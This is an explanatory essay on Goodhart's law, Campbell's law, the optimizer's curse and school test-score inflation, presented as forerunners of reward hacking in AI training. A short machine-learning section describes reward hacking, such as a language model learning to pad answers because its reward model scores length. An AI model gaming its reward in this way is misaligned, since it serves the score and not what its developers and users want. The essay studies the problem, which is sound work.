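# Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the optimizer's curse as forerunners of reward hacking

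## What did Goodhart and Campbell claim, and how do their laws differ?

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, both from the 1970s, describe how a good measure can become unreliable once people start to base decisions on it. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and Donald Campbell was an American social psychologist who studied how to tell whether government programmes succeed. Researchers in artificial intelligence now cite both men because they train AI systems to earn a numerical score, and the systems sometimes earn it without doing the job that the score stands for.

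Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, took an example from the sociologist Peter Blau about an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff hurried through interviews that did little good. When managers counted the people placed in jobs, the staff worked on whoever was easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the office. The *true objective* is what the designer, manager or policymaker wants, and it is usually hard to measure. Here it was helping people who struggle to find work. Cases handled and people placed were *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the true objective. Placements were presumably the better proxy, since a job is closer to the objective than an interview is, but counting them still drew help away from the people who most needed it.

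### British money after 1971

Goodhart wrote about inflation. Central banks cannot set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s many of them targeted the money stock, the cash and bank deposits that people and companies hold, which they could influence more directly. They expected spending, and then prices, to follow it. The money stock was a proxy for their true objective, low inflation.

Except for a few short breaks, the British authorities had relied on direct limits on bank lending since 1939. The big banks also ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid depositors. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that by the end of the 1960s, politicians, officials and bankers all wanted to end the lending limits. In September 1971 the Bank of England abolished them, the cartel ended, and the Bank set out to control the money supply mainly through interest rates.

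That plan needed a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money people want to hold. Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, had reported one in 1970. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a research paper from the Bank, wrote the relationship in this form:

log M* = a₀ + a₁ log Y + a₂ log P + a₃ log(1 + r)

Here M* is the money people wish to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on a competing asset, such as a three-month loan to a local authority. Economists expect a₃ to be negative, because people keep less money in the bank when they can earn more elsewhere. Actual holdings move towards M*, and for M3, the broad measure of money, they closed about 36% of the gap each quarter. If the coefficients stay the same, a central bank can calculate how far to raise r to reduce the money stock.

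They did not remain stable. Hacche fitted the equation to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used it to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, which includes deposits that pay interest, the forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen in about one quarter in twenty. The equation for companies' holdings did just as badly, with an error of more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The forecasts for narrow money, M1, were much better, with only two errors more than twice the standard error. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong" in 1972 and argues that the error contributed to the monetary explosion of those years.

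Hacche's explanation was that while the cartel lasted, banks did not compete for deposits on price, so a rise in interest rates made other assets more attractive than money. After 1971 the banks began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. The return on holding money now rose with market rates, so depositors no longer responded in the same way when the Bank raised rates. Goodhart thought that some well-placed borrowers could even, arguably, profit by taking out a bank loan and putting the money back on deposit, which increased the money stock without any matching spending. When Hacche added the rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

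The banks competed, as the reform had encouraged them to, and companies put their cash where it earned most. Nobody falsified figures or cheated a regulator. The Bank's staff had partly foreseen this outcome. Three internal notes from autumn 1969, one of them by Goodhart, had warned that if the lending limits and the cartel were removed together, the Bank would need some power to restrain what banks could bid for deposits.

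Goodhart presented "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" at a conference held by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. The bank identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. The law's standard wording is that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a short reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation was that by 1975 the old relationships between money and the economy had weakened in many countries, and in most of them the breakdown was worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target.

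Most of the support for Goodhart's claim comes from that comparison, because the British episode alone is poor evidence. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1972–74 would have disturbed many economic relationships. The 1971 reform changed how banks behaved, and would have done so even if nobody had been aiming at M3. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* shows that the Bank and the Treasury were pursuing unpublished objectives for the money supply from 1971, so a target could have been to blame even though the government published none until 1976.

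Luck may also explain part of the pattern Goodhart saw across countries. Central banks tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest record up to that date, and the steadiest of several records is likely to be partly due to luck. The chosen measure could therefore be expected to be somewhat less steady afterwards, even if no bank or depositor changed its behaviour. Decision analysts call this selection effect the optimizer's curse. The cross-country pattern is not enough to distinguish it from a response to control.

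### The Lucas critique

Goodhart's remark lacked a theory, but in 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas provided one for a related idea. Economists of the time forecast the effects of policy with large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that the equations in these models summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy will change those decisions, and therefore the equations, so forecasting its effects with the old equations is unsound.

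The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. A government might try to exploit this tendency by keeping inflation permanently higher to raise employment. But firms would come to expect the inflation, plan around it, and stop hiring the extra workers. Lucas recommended modelling what a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving behaviour from that.

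Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's critique and is somewhat broader. In the *Goodhart's law* entry, he points out that the authorities respond to a target too. Once they have announced one, they want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct, or ignore it when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result. Lucas's argument concerns the people subject to a policy, while Goodhart, who had spent seventeen years inside a central bank, also included the people who make it.

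### Campbell's two pessimistic laws

Campbell came to the subject from evaluation research, the study of whether social programmes have their intended effects. He saw official statistics as something like votes, in that people will fight over them once they help to settle decisions. This led him to two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" bear on the number. The second is that this reliance also makes the number more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell confined the laws to "at least" the American scene and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

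Campbell gives one anecdote that is close to a natural experiment. Chicago had elaborate precautions for counting votes and very few for the census, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long been used to decide who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently been used to decide very little. However, he compares only the reputations of the two counts and gives no measured error for either.

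Campbell's police example shows the difference between the two laws more clearly. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of reported crimes that they solve. Jerome Skolnick, whose 1966 study Campbell relies on, found officers who failed to record complaints or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. This makes the rate misleading and is hard to detect, because no independent record of complaints exists. Worse, Skolnick found that the measure also distorted sentencing. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the less time he might serve, because each confession raised the clearance rate and the police rewarded him in the plea bargain. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

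In Soviet industry, targets could do just as much harm even when the reported figures were accurate. Planners could reasonably summarize a factory's output by its money value, its total weight or the number of items, but each measure became a bad guide once it was the official goal. Factories judged by value kept making a single product to avoid the delay of retooling. A nail factory judged by weight made its largest nails, and one judged by the number of items made its smallest. As a result, the country had too many of some goods and too few of others that it badly needed.

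Campbell's last example, the Vietnam War, suggests that a stricter measure may not solve the problem. Early estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe, so the American military replaced them with a deliberately conservative figure, the number of enemy bodies left on the battlefield. This figure was meant to be harder to inflate on paper, but units could still raise it by killing people. Once the military judged battalions by it, having bodies to count became an aim in itself, in competition with older aims such as holding territory. Campbell linked the massacre of villagers at My Lai to this pressure.

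### From a remark to a slogan

Most people who cite Goodhart's law today mean a sentence that Goodhart did not write: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It came out of British debates about accountability. In a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin gave the name "Goodhart's law" to the idea that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities.

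The new wording changed the claim. Goodhart wrote that a relationship between quantities, such as interest rates and the money stock, tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. The slogan is about a single quantity that stops being a good measure, and it allows no exceptions. It also gives no mechanism. Strathern illustrated it with an example that neither Goodhart nor Campbell had discussed. She observed that the more students are expected to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about an individual student. This can happen without cheating, even if every student deserves the grade, because a standard that nearly everybody meets no longer distinguishes between them.

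So the popular version applies more widely but explains less. It is easy to apply to hospitals, schools or software, which is probably why it spread. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

### Who was first?

Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell deserved the credit, and traced versions of Campbell's law back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim says more firmly that Goodhart and Campbell noticed the problem independently and that Campbell noticed it first.

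The dates of the famous texts do not settle whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Campbell's paper is dated December 1976, more than a year after Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Its opening note mentions a version given at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, which would put Campbell first, although the note does not establish that the two laws were already in that version. The earlier formulations that Rodamar cites are better evidence, and they seem enough to give Campbell priority for the general claim about social indicators. They are weaker evidence against Goodhart's priority for his own claim, which was about statistical relationships in monetary control. The older rivals for that claim are economists such as Ragnar Frisch, who had set out the logic of the Lucas critique in 1938.

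Campbell did not present the phenomenon as a discovery. He cited studies of Soviet management from 1954 and 1957, as well as a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway, which he called a "pessimistic essay" on the harm that performance measures do. Ridgway and Blau both described staff changing their work to fit a count two decades before either law had a name, and Ridgway doubted that using several measures at once would solve the problem. The choice between Goodhart and Campbell is mostly about whose name the idea should carry.

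### Where the two laws part

Goodhart and Campbell described different things. Goodhart's law can apply even when the people being measured don't care about the measure. The companies that moved cash into certificates of deposit in 1972 had no stake in the published figure for M3, and probably few of their treasurers thought about it. They responded to interest rates, and a relationship that the Bank relied on broke down as a side effect. Campbell's laws are about people who stand to gain or lose by the measure, such as police officers, factory managers and field commanders.

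Campbell claimed that using an indicator to make decisions tends to damage the process it measures, and Goodhart's law includes no such claim. When M3 becomes unreliable, a central bank loses an indicator and may make bad policy until it notices. A police force that trades lighter sentences for confessions damages law enforcement itself, and no longer using the clearance rate will not undo the bargains already struck. Campbell also made his laws a matter of degree. The pressure to corrupt an indicator rises with its use, so one that affects few decisions may stay reliable for a long time. He noted that a few American indicators, including the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion although the government used them in decisions, which is in some tension with his own rule.

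Goodhart and Campbell both illustrated their laws with cases in which people change what they do. Neither law covers the error that comes just from picking the highest of several uncertain scores. Campbell did know of a closely related error. He mentions rumours that some remedial teaching programmes took only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those pupils had just had a bad day, so the group would tend to do better on the second test even if the teaching achieved nothing. Selection errors matter a good deal in machine learning, where a program can pick from thousands of candidates in a few minutes.

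### The machine learning vocabulary

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to make actions that earned high numbers more likely. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*. A chess program's policy turns a position into a move. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the policy is the model itself, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word. The *reward function* is the procedure that produces the number, which in a game may be the points on the screen. The reward function is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, because they rarely have a formula for it.

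Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers often train a second model to estimate it. In *training from human feedback*, people read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which assigns each answer a score r, so that the scores predict those choices. A common assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is fitted to a limited number of human judgements, and its scores are then used in place of further judgements.

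A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system generates n answers to a question, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, the reward model has no influence. As n grows, the chosen answer depends more on the reward model's scores, including their errors.

Developers also need to know how far training has moved a system from the original model. They usually measure this with the *KL divergence*, named after Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced it. For each answer from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the original model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always gives one particular answer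 that the original model gave one time in a hundred, it is log 100, or about 4.6. To keep the policy close to the original model, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence.

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means getting a high reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones because they usually contained more information. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn to score longer answers higher even when they contain no more information. Reinforcement learning will then produce padding, and the score will rise while the answers get no better. This can happen without the language model having any awareness of being scored, since training strengthens whatever behaviour received a high score. *Overoptimization* occurs when developers keep pushing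 the score up after the answers have stopped improving.

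## Why does the best-looking option disappoint even when nobody cheats?

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is honest and unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts had not properly appreciated it. Best-of-n selection is subject to the effect because it keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the effect as a variety of Goodhart's law called regressional Goodhart.

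### How choosing creates the error

Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, each truly worth 100. Her analysts' estimate for each is equally likely to be 90 or 110, and the errors are independent. She picks the project with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is 110 three times out of four, so the estimate for the project she picks averages 105. Since the project is worth 100, she is disappointed by 5 on average.

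She picks the first project half the time. Its estimate averages 105 when she picks it and 95 when she doesn't, which makes 100 overall. "Unbiased" refers only to that overall average. The cases where she picks the project are not a fair sample of all cases, because a lucky error is part of why she picks it.

The general argument is short. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value, μ, as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. The estimate V comes from a limited study, and for any given true values it is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result in one line:

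V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last quantity averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased and the true values alone determine which option is b. So the first quantity, the disappointment, averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than b. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or follow any particular distribution.

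### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options, each with a true value of 0. The errors in the estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best-looking option means taking the highest of the three estimates. All three fall below 0 only one time in eight, so the chosen option looks better than it is seven times in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. If the standard deviation were $1 million, the expected disappointment would be $850,000.

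The disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 1.54 standard deviations with ten options, about 2 with thirty, and about 3.2 with a thousand. The figure for thirty comes from a passage in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The choice does no harm here, because every option is worth the same. The manager has a problem only if her plans rely on receiving 0.85.

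The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share errors. Rival plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one guess about how much oil is in the ground, and a mistake in that guess raises or lowers all their estimates together. In the two-project example, if both estimates were always high together or low together, the chosen estimate would average 100 and there would be no disappointment on average. If one were always high when the other was low, the manager would always choose an estimate of 110, and the average disappointment would double to 10.

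Real differences between the options also reduce the disappointment, because the option chosen is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated the choice among three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, for different separations Δ. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them that their published figures were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the problem to an error in their simulation.

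| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong figures seem to come from subtracting the value of the best option, rather than the chosen one, from the winning estimate. At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the published 0.22. But the manager picks a worse option 27% of the time, so her choice is worth only about 0.68 on average, and the gap is 0.54.

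Nearly two-thirds of the curse remains when options differ by one standard deviation of error, whereas the uncorrected figures implied that such options would be largely safe from it. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, dated December 2019, still reprint the uncorrected figures.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a *prior*, a description of what such options are usually worth. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The expected true value, given the estimate, is then

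m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The weight w is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the error is large. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) had already applied the same formula to firms choosing between projects.

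Shrinkage can reverse a choice. For example, if the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, analysts might estimate option A at 10 with an error of 1 and option B at 12 with an error of 4. A's estimate gets a weight of 9/10 and shrinks to 9.5. B's gets a weight of 9/25 and shrinks to 7.52. A is now ahead by almost 2, because most of B's original lead was probably noise.

If every option has the same prior and the same error, all the weights are equal and the ranking doesn't change, so the manager makes the same choice but expects less from it.

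The formula removes the curse because it gives the average true value of all the options that would receive a given estimate. The manager chooses by looking at the estimates, so once she has applied the formula to them, she learns nothing more about an option from having chosen it. This is also why the formula doesn't include the number of options. The highest of thirty estimates tends to be higher than the highest of three, and the formula subtracts more from a higher estimate.

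Rasmusen used this reasoning to explain why managers so often turn down projects that look profitable. Suppose a firm's present method is known to be worth 100, while new methods average 90 with a standard deviation of 15. If the estimates also have an error of 15, a new method's estimated value must reach 110 before the firm should adopt it. With an error of 40, it must reach 171. The manager in this example is cautious only because the estimates are noisy and the present method's value is known, not because of any dislike of risk or reason to distrust the staff.

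### The prior nobody knows

One objection is that the manager may have no idea what m and τ are. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and readers of Muehlhauser's post made similar complaints. One reader argued that the adjusted figures still rest on prior guesses, so the method may only hide old mistakes.

Taking the estimates at face value does not avoid the problem, because it also assumes a prior, and usually a bad one. It gives the same answer as the formula does when τ is enormous, which amounts to assuming that options of almost any value are about equally common.

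The manager doesn't always need an exact prior either. A rough idea of how such projects usually turn out can be enough to choose between A and B. In the example, with the prior mean at 5, A remains the better choice for any τ below about 6. To prefer B, she would have to believe that at least one option in eight is truly worth 12 or more, compared with one in a hundred under the original prior. With τ at 3, A remains better for any prior mean below about 8.7.

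The choice is more sensitive to the size of the errors than to the prior. If B's error were 2 instead of 4, its estimate would shrink only to 9.85, and B would win. Analysts may well be less sure how accurate their estimates are than how projects usually turn out, so this seems the more serious problem.

When there are many similar options, the manager can use their estimates to work out the prior. The average of the estimates gives m, the prior mean. Their variance is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the error variance leaves the variance of the true values. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the true values have a standard deviation of 3, because 25 − 16 = 9. This method, called empirical Bayes, needs a fair number of options and a reasonable figure for the error, and it helps little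 with a one-off decision about something unprecedented.

Priors have also worked well in genetics, where researchers scan many gene variants and report those with the strongest apparent effects. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) compared Bayesian estimates with a standard correction that uses no prior. The Bayesian estimates varied less and did better in studies with little power to detect an effect, where selection exaggerates the findings most.

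Ben-Haim proposes a method that doesn't use a prior. The manager sets the lowest result she could accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most units of its own error before the result fell below that level. If she needs at least 8, A's estimate can be too high by two units and B's by only one, so she picks A. She would switch to B only if she needed more than about 9.3. She still has to know the errors, but instead of estimating what projects are usually worth, she decides the lowest result she can accept, which may be easier.

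Other statisticians keep the same choice but correct its forecast. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) developed estimates and confidence intervals that remove the bias for a selected option, and applied them to job training programmes and to neighbourhoods that policymakers might choose for their economic opportunities. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested several corrections in simulations, some of them based on data from a platform for online experiments, and found that none was best in every case. When the options were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, in which the analyst picks the winner on one part of the data, values it on another, and then swaps the parts. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed widely, which fits the corrected table, where a wide separation leaves little bias to remove.

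Nobody can calculate exactly how much to discount the highest estimate without making assumptions, and for a truly new option those assumptions may be little better than guesses. But that uncertainty is no reason to believe the estimate as it stands.

### Oil leases and later rediscoveries

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a close relative of the optimizer's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had asked them to prevent a repeat of a sale in which it won everything it bid for, which strained its budget for a couple of years.

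Suppose several companies bid for drilling rights on a tract of land that would be worth the same to any of them. None knows how much oil is there, so each relies on its own experts. Even if the experts are right on average, the company with the most optimistic experts will tend to win, and it will probably have overestimated the tract's value. This is called the *winner's curse*. Capen and his colleagues remarked that a company might feel fine after beating two or three rivals, but ought to feel ill after beating fifty. A 1975 paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, built a formal model to check their hypothesis and found that it held much more generally.

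In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the winner may still profit, but the prize is worth less than the experts' estimate. The milder version is essentially the optimizer's curse, except that many people estimate one thing instead of one person estimating many.

Thaler describes an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that shows how strong the selection can be. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' guesses were too low, at $5.13 on average, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the average winning bid was $10.01, because each jar went to the highest bidder rather than a typical one.

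The evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. This gap suggests that the bidders' estimates differed widely, but it does not prove that the winners overpaid. One study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, sold between 1954 and 1969, found that 62% were dry and that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease. A second study of the same sales used different assumptions, including a lower discount rate, and found that the companies made money, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. These sales therefore give better support to the milder version of the curse, in which winners earn less than they expected, than to the harsher one, in which they lose money.

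Thaler also points out that the engineers' decision to publish was shrewd. A company that lowers its bids alone avoids overpaying but wins few leases, so it does better if its rivals also learn to bid less.

Researchers in other fields reached the same result. In finance, Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that when a firm adopts only a few of the many projects it considers, those few tend to earn less than forecast, even if the forecasts are unbiased across the whole set. In organisation studies, Harrison and March showed in 1984 that decisions with many alternatives or great uncertainty tend to bring what they called postdecision surprise. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring a lecturer. The more candidates it interviews, the better its choice will be, but the more likely the new lecturer is to fall short of expectations.

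*The Optimizer's Curse* cites this earlier work by Capen and his colleagues, Brown, and Harrison and March. Smith and Winkler added a general statement of the problem, a memorable name and a remedy for decision analysts.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reached the idea independently. In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, he recalls "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Decision trees are diagrams that alternate between chance events and choices. If an analyst picks the better-looking branch at each choice and then averages those estimates to value the whole tree, the total comes out too high. Gelman's group studied many two-way choices, whereas Smith and Winkler had studied a single choice among many options. The 2007 paper has had three citations in almost twenty years. Gelman suspects its title was too dry, and thinks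 Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the problem's importance.

People may have kept rediscovering the effect partly because it is easy to mistake for a human failing. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at large American companies, in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in project proposals were too high. Of these, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Selection could have given them the same impression even if the forecasters were honest and competent. In principle, a firm could tell the difference by checking the forecasts for projects it turned down. If staff were padding their forecasts, these would also be too high, whereas under selection alone they would be too low on average, like the 95 for the project the manager passed over. But firms seldom carry out the projects they reject, so they rarely have the results to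 compare with the forecasts.

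## How did researchers measure inflated test scores in schools?

Selection alone can inflate a score, but Campbell's law is about people who work to raise it. The best measurements of the inflation they cause come from American schools, because pupils can take a second test that nobody has prepared them for.

Campbell described an early scandal from an experiment in Texarkana around 1970. Private contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons into schools to help children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The contractors replied that they had done nothing wrong, because the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

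Campbell thought a test was a good indicator of what children know only as long as teachers aimed at general competence rather than the score. He added that people were still debating whether contractors could fairly drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such drilling is harder to judge than leaking answers, because the pupils may have learned something. Later researchers looked for *score inflation*, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure.

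### The logic of an audit

A maths test has room for only a few dozen questions, which stand in for a much larger body of knowledge. An *audit test* is a second test of the same skills whose results have few consequences. If pupils have become better at maths, they should also do better on the audit test, but if they have only become better at the first test, most of the gain will not appear on the second.

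Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, set out the reasoning formally. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be a pupil's mastery of each skill, and let the test score be some function of them, ζ = f(π). The test weight of skill i is then

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

which is how fast the score rises as the pupil gets better at that skill. Each skill also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people draw from the score, such as that a child is good at maths. A teacher can inflate scores when the two sets of weights differ, by concentrating on skills that count for more on the test than they do in the subject.

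Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics and the test covers five of them. Pupils start out knowing half of each topic. Their teacher then moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, so that pupils know 70% of the tested topics and 40% of the others. The test score rises from 50% to 70%, but knowledge of the whole subject rises only from 50% to 55%. An audit test that covered all ten topics would show the smaller gain.

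When little depends on a test, covering five topics is usually enough to measure what pupils know, because pupils who know those five tend to know the others as well. The teacher in the example weakened that correlation by relying on it, which is close to Goodhart's original claim about statistical relationships. Experiments on reward models use much the same design, with a hidden gold reward as the audit.

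### One district, two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district published each school's results. It used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another with a similar format from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for that test for four years.

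The table gives the median school's score as a grade equivalent. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In maths, the median score fell to 3.7 when the district changed tests and then rose to 4.3. Pupils were still four months behind the pupils of 1986 on the old test, even though the official results suggested a recovery. The old test also compared them with a national sample drawn seven years earlier than the new test's. After adjusting for that difference, the researchers put their score on the old test at 3.7. The typical school was therefore average in maths, although the official results showed it six months ahead of the country.

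Reading scores fit the pattern less well. Scores on the new test hardly rose after 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated. By 1990 the typical school did about equally well on both tests once the tests used comparable national samples. The fall in scores on the old test since 1986 may mean that teachers had once coached pupils for it, but a real decline in reading would also have lowered scores.

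The researchers checked whether the pupils had scored lower because they didn't try on a test that did not count. They gave about 135 other pupils in the district a parallel version of its current test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The results on the two versions differed by no more than one month of schooling. Low effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, although the extra practice could have hidden some of its effect. The result also suggests that teachers had not leaked the official questions, because a leak would have raised only the official scores.

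The pupils' advantage seems to have come from familiarity with the type of question. Another group took a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content, partly with open-ended questions. After the researchers adjusted for the new test's difficulty, based on pupils in two other districts, this group scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

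### Kentucky and Texas

Later audits mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and schools receive no results, so teachers gain little by preparing pupils for it.

Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its state test, KIRIS. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise in scores was real. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) lists their study among those that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. It also cites an earlier review, in which scores on Kentucky's fourth-grade reading test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation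 while NAEP scores did not rise.

Kentucky's teachers seem to have known this. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. By 1998, reviewers of the system wrote in a draft that they were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state made a change, according to Education Week (1998).

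Texas made pupils pass its test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and used the scores to judge teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but only by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gains in Texas were similar to those across the country.

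NAEP and TAAS results differed most on racial gaps. On NAEP, white fourth-graders were a standard deviation ahead of black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, slightly further than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking quickly. The results may have differed partly because TAAS was too easy for some pupils, which would hide how far ahead the strongest were.

Texas made real progress in one subject, fourth-grade maths, where its NAEP scores improved more than the country's, although its gains on TAAS were much larger. Low effort on NAEP is a weaker objection here than in the 1991 study, because pupils presumably make as little effort one year as another, which lowers every year's scores but leaves the gains roughly unchanged.

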